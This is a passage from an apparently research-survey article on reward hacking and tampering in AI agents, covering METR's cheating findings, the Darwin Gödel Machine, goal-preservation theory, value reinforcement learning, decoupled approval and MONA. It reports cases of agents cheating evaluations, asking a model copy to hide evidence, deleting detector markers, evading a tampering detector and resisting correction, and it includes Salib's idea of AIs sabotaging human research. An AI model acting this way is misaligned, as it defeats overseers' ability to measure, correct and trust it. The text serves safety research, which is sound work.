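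None of these estimates is a robust measurement, and METR doesn't present them as robust. The higher ones are far longer than the tasks used to produce them. Counting cheating as failure also introduces bias, because a model that took the answer might have been able to work it out. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend led METR to think that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of comparable models, so 270 hours is not a sensible estimate of its ability.

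Both of METR's examples are reward hacking in the broad sense but not tampering. Although the model obtained information it wasn't supposed to have, the scoring rule stayed in place and was applied to real submissions. The exploit hidden in a submission is closer to tampering because it acts on the test machinery, and with a slightly different purpose it would be an attack on the score. METR's definition of cheating would also cover such an attack, so readers can't tell from the total how much of the cheating was tampering.

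The model wasn't in training during these tests, so no reward was shaping it as it worked. Its cheating reflects habits it already had, or its reading of the instructions. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats. It also reports that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and that the review didn't change the post's conclusions.

METR finds some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, because a developer that can catch this much cheating would probably catch more dangerous tendencies as well. If later models cheated far less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to hide it. This argument has some merit, but it makes the evidence hard to interpret, because frequent cheating is a bad sign about the model and a fall in detected cheating is reassuring only if the detectors still work. The incidents that OpenAI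 shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Programs that edit themselves

In all these cases, people built the agent, and the agent found a way to reach its score. A program that rewrites its own code can also change the machinery that reports on it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, a system built to improve its own ability to write software. The system's name alludes to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version tries each change out instead of requiring a proof.

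It starts from a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary program code that tells the model how to work and gives it tools. The language model itself never changes. The program keeps an archive of agents and repeats the same cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
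2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts benchmark tasks, starting with 10 and moving on to more if it does well.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The archive matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. The best agent in one run had two ancestors that did worse than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, a bad edit made further progress harder. When they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the changes, early gains soon tapered off.

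After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were the sort a programmer might make, such as having the agent edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or write several solutions and have a model choose among them.

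Selecting agents by score can favor those that have merely learned the test, and this seems to have happened a little here. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Most of the gain still looks real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the original agent scored 14.2%. When the researchers replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent with the same new model solved 19%.

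The tampering came in a smaller experiment, where the agents' own code helped produce the score. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that the language model sometimes faked the use of a tool, writing out a command to run some tests and a report that they had all passed, when it had run nothing. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, adds that the agent later read its own fake log and took the tests as passed. Sakana AI calls this an example of reward hacking, but it looks more like a mistake by the agent, because a fake log wouldn't by itself make the agent's code pass the benchmark's tests.

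The researchers then asked the program to stop the model from faking tool calls. They had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 on each task for avoiding faked calls and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

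In a run of 150 cycles, one agent reached 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried various remedies, including removing invented tool calls from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite explicit instructions to leave the markers alone. The model then had no markers to imitate and produced none, so the detector flagged nothing even though the fabrications continued.

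This is a purer case of input tampering than the inflated grades, because the scoring function never changed but the agent had cut off the information it relied on. Zhang and colleagues call it "objective hacking" and compare it to reward hacking. It is harder to say whether it was deliberate. The researchers had hidden the scoring function from the agents, and the comments in the edited code describe a switch to a more structured log format, so the change could have been innocent tidying-up. But the agent had been told not to touch the markers, and Zhang and colleagues found that such hacking was more frequent when agents could see the scoring function, which suggests that at least some agents used what they knew about the test.

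The reason for the edit may not matter much for what happens next. The program favours high-scoring parents, so disabling the detector makes an agent more likely to have offspring. If nobody had read the code, the perfect score would have counted as the run's best result. Sakana AI says that people caught the problem quickly because the archive records every change and its ancestry. Checking that record worked for a two-step lineage with a short edit, but it gets harder as the edits become longer and more numerous. The experiment was a case study with three tasks, so it can't show how often self-editing programs will tamper with their own scoring.

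The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as the Darwin machine's successor, rates an agent by the promise of its whole *clade*, the agent and its descendants. The aim is to favour agents that lead to good agents over those that merely score well now. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value of this measure could imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real program has to estimate the value from test results, so if a descendant disabled a detector, its ancestors would also get credit for the false score.

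In the Darwin machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns past results into instructions for the next improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents, which they call hyperagents, rewrite that procedure too. This is useful outside programming, where getting better at a task such as writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. Hyperagents matched the Darwin machine's gains on Polyglot and beat it at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They also built themselves aids such as a lasting memory and a record of their own performance. The improved procedures carried over to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

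The researchers don't claim runaway improvement. They used fixed sets of tasks and fixed language models, and in the main experiments the program couldn't change how agents were evaluated or how parents were chosen. They think a fully self-referential program would eventually control both, and they have already tried letting their program alter how it chooses parents. Handing over evaluation is riskier, because a program that can edit the test as well as the agent can raise its score by making the test easier, and the score is its only measure of improvement.

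## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep its goals?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that a sufficiently capable agent wouldn't raise its score by editing its own test, even if it easily could. He claims that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their ways of measuring utility from corruption. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that advanced AI systems of any design will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

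*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short 2008 conference talk, goes through the reasoning step by step. When an agent rewrites its software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A better algorithm therefore helps it forever, while an edit that subtly alters its goals does harm forever, judged by its current goals. The agent therefore has reason to study itself closely before editing anything, and to state its goals explicitly so that later versions don't lose them.

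The agent also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste energy, and other people can exploit the inconsistency. An agent that removed every flaw of this kind would behave as if it were maximising a utility function. The best way to maximise a utility function is to keep maximising it rather than switch to another. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If a malicious agent gave it the goal of burning them, it would start working against what it now values.

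He applies the same reasoning to wireheading, using a chess machine much like Tyler's prime-finder. The machine will increase the number in the register that counts its wins if that number is its utility. But if its utility is the number of games it wins, it will reject that change, because a version of itself that spent its time on the register would win fewer games. He assumes here that the goal already refers to the world, one of Tyler's two conditions.

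In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which Yampolskiy quotes, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want to kill and knows the pill would make him more likely to. Yudkowsky takes this to support a "folk theorem" (a result that people in a field accept without a formal proof) that, under ordinary circumstances, rational agents only modify themselves in ways that preserve their utility functions.

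Omohundro gives three exceptions, which arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world:

- The function may refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it should set the function to zero.
- The function may take up a lot of memory, and the agent may delete parts that it never expects to use.
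- The agent may gain by changing its goals where others can see. It could give itself a taste for costly revenge and show this to its enemies as a deterrent, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper on Omohundro's website, adds the case of a criminal system that accepts law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid prison. Omohundro calls his exceptions odd cases. That seems right for the first two, but any agent that deals with people or rivals might gain by visibly changing its goals. If the change is real, the agent will still have its new goals after the threat has passed.

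### Three ways to value the future

Gandhi refuses the pill because he predicts what it would do to him and judges the result by his present values. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that an agent needs to do both to keep its goals. At each step *t* in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function *u*ₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step. Each utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor of γ per step. It can make any change to itself at any time. Real agents can't, but a guarantee that holds for this agent also covers less capable ones.

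They define three agents. Writing *h*ₖ for the history up to step *k*, and adding over every step *k* from *t* onwards, the agents value the future as follows:

- *Hedonistic*: the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ × *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ). The agent scores each future step by the goal it will have then.
- *Ignorant*: the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ × *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ), on the assumption that its present policy will choose all later actions. The agent scores the future by its present goal but overlooks the effect of a modification on its behaviour.
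- *Realistic*: the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ × *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ), with each later policy choosing its own actions. The agent scores the future by its present goal and predicts how its modified self will behave.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is a whole game, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the agent wins 80% of its games, and γ is 0.9. If it makes the replacement during the first game, it still plays that game as well as before. Afterwards it has no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones, so suppose it loses every later game.

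| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of swapping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | Swap |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.8 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because every game, even a lost one, will score full marks under the new goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a goal that is always satisfied is optimal for such an agent, whatever has happened so far. Eurisko did something similar when it revised its standards and then met them by doing nothing.

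The ignorant agent does not distinguish between the two futures, because it expects to keep playing as it does now. It has no incentive to ruin itself but may do so by accident. Designers can easily build such an agent by treating it as separate from the world it acts on. Everitt and colleagues count even accidental damage as self-modification if it changes the agent's future policy, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer.

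Only the realistic agent refuses the swap. The theorem shows that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof starts with a policy that acts optimally and is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. Handing over to that successor would lower the expected value below what the original policy could achieve, so an optimal policy won't do it. The same reasoning then applies to whichever successor it does choose. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

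An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification. This is also true of the ignorant agent, which could keep its goal but has no reason to. Designers need the newer theorem's stronger guarantee that no optimal policy makes harmful modifications.

Everitt and colleagues admit that their result is "nearly tautological", since a realistic agent is defined to maximise its original utility function and so does well by it. The result is useful because it identifies two design mistakes that would defeat Omohundro's argument. But it doesn't show that the original goal is a good one. In their chess example, the agent's utility is the reward that the chess program reports. A realistic version would refuse to replace that goal, but it might still alter the program to report wins it hadn't earned. They use "wireheading" only for this kind of interference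 with evidence or reward from the environment, so the theorem isn't about wireheading in their sense.

### Who is allowed to change the goal?

The same idea works for reinforcement learners, whose goal is specified by a reward program. In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call it *current-reward-function optimisation* and think Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, for his Gödel machine. At step *t*, let *S*ₜ be the state of the world and Θₜ the settings of the reward program. An ordinary agent choosing an action at step *k* tries to maximise the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, so it gains if the settings become more generous. A current-reward-function agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) instead. It simulates possible futures and scores them all with the current reward program, so a more generous program later adds nothing to the total.

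The settings may still change, which would change the agent's objective. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency* (TI). A *TI-considering* agent takes this possibility into account when it plans, while a *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would keep its present objective and control all its future actions.

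The difference matters when the designers have made a mistake. In the grid world where the reward program wrongly rewards rocks, walking over the user's tile corrects the program. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, the shortest route to them crosses that tile, and only the final reward counts. The TI-considering agent predicts that if it crosses the tile, its corrected self will bring in the diamond and leave the rocks. Its present rule gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, so that outcome is worth −1. The agent therefore takes the long way round, which lets it keep its rule and bring in both rocks, an outcome worth 2.

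The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather both rocks whichever route it takes. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it takes the short route, gets corrected, and gathers the diamond as its designers intended. It also has no reason to seek the user out, so it would have stayed uncorrected if the tile had been out of its way.

The TI-considering agent is the 2016 paper's realistic agent renamed, and the TI-ignoring agent plans much like that paper's ignorant agent. The blind spot that could let a TI-ignoring agent damage itself by accident therefore also lets people correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward program from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that protects its goals is desirable only if those goals are right or will never need changing, and designers can rarely be sure of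 either.

Resistance to correction is one of several drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2016 that a realistic agent designed to learn its values gradually would want to change itself into one that no longer learns. It might also remove any tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent takes, are TI-considering by default. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action next whatever it does, may be TI-ignoring by default.

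They also describe designs that plan for corrections without resisting them. A *direct learning* agent tries to maximise the reward its designers intended and treats whatever the user does as evidence about it. In the grid world, it goes to the user as soon as it can if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy. But somebody has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept. An agent that wants information might also interrogate the user by force to get it.

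A *counterfactual* agent instead estimates what the reward program would have become if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, and maximises the reward from that version. It can't gain by influencing updates to the program, but it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy.

These results depend on conditions that Omohundro's exceptions violate. For a TI-considering agent to have no reason to change its reward function, the function must meet three conditions. It must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails when an agent changes its goals to deter an enemy or deletes part of them to free memory. The function must also be *state-based*, meaning that it scores the world and not itself, which rules out a utility function that refers to itself. Finally, it must carry no information about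 what will happen next, or the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions may not hold fully in practice.

### Small errors that grow

The 2016 theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that don't quite manage this. They call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if its choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted utility compared with the best choice available. One might expect such an agent to lose little by modifying itself. In the worst case, however, the loss at step *t*, valued from that step onwards, can grow to about

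ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

The maximum is all the utility the agent could obtain. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ from the first step, and the agent tolerates anything up to ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44 steps and the full 10 after 66. The chess agent could replace itself with a program that plays well for 66 games and then loses forever, because the loss, discounted to the present, is less than 0.01.

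An agent that can't modify itself avoids this as long as its program stays within ε of the best choice in every later situation, as Tětek and colleagues assume. A self-modifying agent may have replaced its program with one that doesn't stay that close. If designers discount the future as much as the agent does, they also lose at most ε. But designers often discount future rewards only to make the calculation manageable, and they would be just as unhappy about the 67th game as about the first.

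The limit applies to the average loss, so the loss in a rare case can be much larger. With the same numbers, a successor that fails completely after an event with a probability of 0.1%, but otherwise works perfectly, is still within the tolerance.

Tětek and colleagues show that, unlike the ε-optimizer, an agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong values or beliefs does not get worse over time. It rejects any change that looks bad according to its beliefs, which are nearly right. When γ is 0.9, an error of up to 0.01 in each step's utility reduces the agent's total by at most 0.2 out of 10. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities it assigns to its next observation can reduce the total by about 1.65. These losses may be larger than the ε-optimizer's at the start, but their limits do not grow over time.

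Exponential decay is the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to perform so badly. In their model, the agent can make any modification at any time, and no human can correct it. It also has no explicit knowledge of its own fallibility, and such knowledge might make it more reluctant to change. Still, making an agent nearly rational doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the worst case.

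Yampolskiy uses a cruder argument to conclude that wireheading by self-improving machines is an unsolved problem. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an agent that came across a pill would have to work out its effects, and nobody can predict the effects of a change perfectly. If a machine judged changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, Yampolskiy argues, one decision in 100 would be wrong, and a machine making trillions of decisions per second would make mistakes as soon as it started running.

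This overstates the problem, because few of those decisions would be about self-modification and not every mistake would destroy the goal. But the risk would still be serious for a much slower machine. At 99% accuracy, with independent errors, it would have only a 37% chance of making 100 modifications without a mistake. To have a 99% chance of making a million without one, it would need an error rate of no more than about one in 100 million.

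Yampolskiy also raises the possibility of an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent learns something that overturns its picture of the world, so that its reward function no longer fits. Judging changes by its present goals is then little help, because it is unclear what those goals mean. He also suggests, less convincingly, that an agent that fully understood its own design would see that its overall aim is to fulfil goals in general, and would switch to easier ones. A hedonistic agent would do that, but a realistic agent has no such general aim. Yampolskiy's verdict still looks right, mainly because the effects of a modification are hard to predict. The theorem that Everitt and colleagues published two years later doesn't answer this objection, since it assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do.

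### An AI that declines to improve itself

An agent that can't predict what will happen to its goals can also choose not to modify itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People fear powerful AI because its goals may differ from theirs, and an AI has the same reason to fear a more powerful successor.

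Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better version of itself. If it gives the successor a copy of its own objective, and that objective counts only the clips a system makes itself, it will have a stronger competitor for the same metal. It could instead have both systems trained on one shared objective, or retrain itself. But training may instil a goal that only correlated with reward, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. In an experiment that Salib describes, an agent learned to collect keys and open chests in places where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

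The paper-clip AI may have learned to value bending metal rather than making clips, and its successor might learn to value casting. The successor would then do better on the official objective but very badly by the AI's own standards. The AI can't simply copy its real goals into the successor, because training has spread them across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read. This is also a problem for Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its goals by making them explicit.

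Salib also finds problems with other routes. Exact copies would have the same goals, but they would compete if each wanted to bend metal *itself*. Faster hardware is less risky, but getting it might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it learns to recognise the danger, improve itself and align its successor. Salib expects that order, because most people can grasp the danger of misaligned AI, only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the choice is up to the AIs. If alignment is easier than he thinks, AIs could improve themselves without risking their own goals, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

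His argument makes self-improvement a gamble. Suppose the chess agent could become a version that wins 95% of its games, with some risk that the new version won't care about chess and will lose them all. An agent that already wins 80% should accept only if the risk is below about 16%. One that wins just 20% should accept any risk up to about 79%, because it has little to lose. An AI that is doing badly by its own standards, or that expects people to replace it soon, may therefore take the chance. Proving in advance that the successor will be reliable would remove the risk.

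Competition could also push AIs into improving themselves even if each would rather not. Salib replies that AIs may find it easier than people do to cooperate, for example by inspecting one another's code, and that there might be only a few of them at first. He also imagines them sabotaging human research to stop people from building anything more powerful.

An AI may also improve itself without first weighing the risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its hyperagent successor rewrote their own code because people had set them up to do it. They aren't counterexamples to Salib's argument, which excludes systems with no model of their own goals. An AI that refuses to improve itself might still wirehead. If its goal is a high number in a register, a successor that would use the register differently is a threat, and the AI can protect the number by not changing itself.

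## Can an agent be made to care about the world and not its sensors?

An agent that guards its goals perfectly will still put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen if its goal is a low reading. Model-based utility functions and value reinforcement learning are meant to remove this motive by making the goal refer to the planet itself. Decoupled approval and MONA leave the agent pursuing a score, but are meant to change its training so that it gains nothing by falsifying the score.

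### Utility calculated on a model

Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that an agent should calculate its utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations. He called this a *model-based utility function*. The agent uses its observations to infer what state the world is in and how each action would change that state, and it applies its utility function to the states it infers. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of an action *a* as

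*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*), adding over all states *s*.

Here *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to state *s* if it takes action *a*, and *u*(*s*) is the utility of that state. The formula includes a reward signal or sensor reading only if the designer puts one into *u*.

Suppose the climate machine can either start a project with a 50% chance of cooling the planet by one degree, or use liquid nitrogen to chill its thermometers by 200 degrees. If utility is the fall in the thermometer readings, the project is worth 0.5 and chilling the thermometers is worth 200. If utility is the fall in the planet's temperature according to the machine's model, the project is still worth 0.5 but chilling the thermometers is worth nothing, because any decent model will predict that it doesn't cool the planet.

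For the same reason, Hibbard's agent has nothing to gain from the delusion box, unlike Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner. The agent's model can include the box as an object, but programming the box to output cold readings doesn't cool the planet in the model. This holds however sure the agent is that the box exists, and Hibbard argued that it still holds when the agent averages over many possible models. The box would also deprive the agent of information it needs to keep its model accurate.

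All this assumes that the designer has based the utility function on the right variable. Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into an *inner state*, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state gains nothing by altering its sensors. But because sensors are part of the world too, a utility function defined over the world's state can also be whatever the sensors report, and an agent with that utility function will wirehead.

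A designer may find it easy to choose the right variable in a hand-written model, because it is labelled "planet temperature". A model learned by a neural network has no such labels. The network may represent the temperature as a pattern spread over thousands of numbers, and it will probably also represent the average thermometer reading. The two have moved together in all the machine's past experience, so a designer searching for whatever tracks the temperature could easily pick the reading instead.

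Everitt and Hutter sketch a partial answer in which the agent adds up utility over every small part of the modelled world. If its goal concerns the temperature of the whole atmosphere, chilling a few thousand thermometers would hardly affect the total. If altering the sensors can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can raise the value of an action by at most ε. The approach resembles Armstrong's idea that a wirehead acts on something much smaller than what its goal concerns. But it requires a model laid out much like the real world and a goal that counts all places about equally. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether those requirements are realistic.

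### Reward as evidence

Designers may not be able to write down the right utility function, especially for a vague goal such as making people happy. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed *value learning*, in which an agent maximises a true utility function that it has to learn from its observations. Everitt and Hutter turn this into a specific scheme, *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function and not as the thing to maximise.

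In their model, a person or program that knows the true utility function looks at the state of the world and issues a reward. Everitt and Hutter distinguish what this judge issues from what the agent receives:

- The *inner reward* is the true utility of the state. A chess referee might issue 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- The *self-delusion function* describes what the agent's sensors do to the inner reward on its way to the agent. Honest sensors leave it unchanged, while rigged ones might turn every reward into 1.
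- The *observed reward* is the result, and it is all that the agent receives.

Treating reward as evidence isn't enough by itself. Suppose a chess agent can steer the game into a neutral position or lose it, and considers two utility functions possible:

| Possible utility function | Initial probability | Value of the neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The referee dislikes losses | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
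| The referee likes losses | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only a referee who likes losses would give 1 for a loss, so the agent will then be certain that it has such a referee and has done perfectly by that referee's standard. It expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from the neutral position, so it rigs the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, their agent values each action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner would.

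Under the constraint, the agent predicts both what its sensor will report in a given state and what an honest sensor would report, given its present uncertainty about the utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions match in every state the action might lead to. In the chess example, an honest sensor would report 1 after a loss with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The rigged sensor always reports 1, so the constraint forbids the plan. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

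This works more generally because the constraint stops the agent from choosing which way its beliefs will move. Let *C*(*u*) be the probability that the agent initially gives to utility function *u*, and *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) its probability after observing reward *r* in state *s*. For any permitted action, averaging the later probability over the rewards it expects gives back *C*(*u*). Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make milk any more likely to be there, although seeing the milk should. The value of a permitted action therefore reduces to

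*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*), adding over all states and utility functions.

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's value calculation, so the agent gains nothing from falsifying it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter designed it to value outcomes by what it will believe after seeing the reward, so it doesn't share the realistic agent's motive to stop learning.

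The scheme was tested on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions. The ordinary reinforcement learner always went to a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. The constrained agent chose only among permitted actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor accurate.

The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to later work. It also doesn't rule out an agent falsifying its reward by accident. Every utility function in the chess example gives the neutral position 0, so the agent may go there with a sensor stuck at 0. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with no reason to falsify its reward usually won't. This seems fair when falsifying it would take an elaborate scheme, but less so when a clumsy robot could do it by accident.

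Choosing the initial probabilities is the bigger difficulty. The agent's two predictions have to agree wherever the sensors are accurate, so Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating the probabilities from a few states in which the designer knows they are. In their toy problem, two well-chosen states were enough to fix the weights of ten utility functions. But no number of these states can distinguish two functions that agree in all of them, such as "cool the planet" and "lower the readings", which differ only when somebody interferes with the thermometers. If the designer's list of possible utility functions includes one that endorses falsified readings, the evidence will never count against it.

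### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes decoupled approval, in which a supervisor rates how desirable an action is, including its later effects. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent only has to find the highest-rated action at each step. The designer doesn't have to identify the right variable or list the possible utility functions.

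Ordinary training rates the action the agent has just taken. If that action tampers with the rating, the agent gets a high rating and learns to repeat it. Uesato and colleagues separate the action taken from the action rated by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and the rating adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

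Suppose the supervisor rates "run the cooling project" at 1 and "chill the thermometers" at 0, but chilling them adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, the project gets 1 and chilling gets 10. If the training is decoupled and the agent chills the thermometers half the time, questions about the project get an average rating of 1 + 5 = 6, and questions about chilling get 0 + 5 = 5. The project stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers, so tampering adds noise but doesn't bias the policy on average.

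The proof assumes that tampering shifts the rating of every action the agent might ask about by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, since some actions may raise only their own ratings. For example, an assistant might recommend addictive games to a user who then comes to approve of such recommendations. In the thermometer example above, suppose chilling the thermometers adds 10 only to the ratings for chilling. If the agent chills them with probability *p*, the average rating for chilling is 10*p*, compared with 1 for the project. Training therefore discourages chilling when *p* is below 10% and encourages it when *p* is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee might hold while such actions remain rare, but they haven't proved one. Decoupling can't help if the agent can overwrite every rating with a constant,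 because the ratings then contain no information.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. REALab stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so an agent can change its score by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

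The agent's task was to collect apples. Small ones were worth 1 each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
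| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from accidentally knocking a block, so the agent with a secure reward serves as the baseline. That agent had no reason to touch the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Compared with this baseline, the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval removed all measurable incentive to tamper.

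Most of the improvement, though, came from having agents seek approval one step at a time. Even without decoupling, these agents tampered far less than the ordinary reinforcement learner. They mostly collected apples and didn't go looking for blocks, but when a block lay near their path, they picked it up and carried it. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering.

Penalising detected tampering is a more obvious remedy, but an agent can learn to avoid detection. The tampering detector was a neural network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident. It caught every tampering episode by an agent that had played no part in its training. But an agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

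Uesato and colleagues report averages over only two training runs for each method. Their supervisor was a program trained with access to the true rewards, so its ratings were much better than those of a busy person, who would find it hard to judge how an action would have turned out when nobody took it. On the other hand, the supervisor wasn't designed to penalise tampering, and Uesato and colleagues say that REALab doesn't satisfy the equal-shift assumption, so the method worked somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof.

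### One step at a time

*MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, relies on the short-sightedness that made such a difference in REALab. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, train an agent to maximise only

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the present step.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. In a causal influence diagram, the agent's present action still affects later rewards, but the agent no longer maximises those rewards. It therefore has no reason to disable a sensor in one step to collect a reward several steps later.

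Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Input tampering here means first pushing a box in front of the camera so that the episode doesn't end after one box goes in. The agent can then put both boxes in the hole and get nearly twice the reward.

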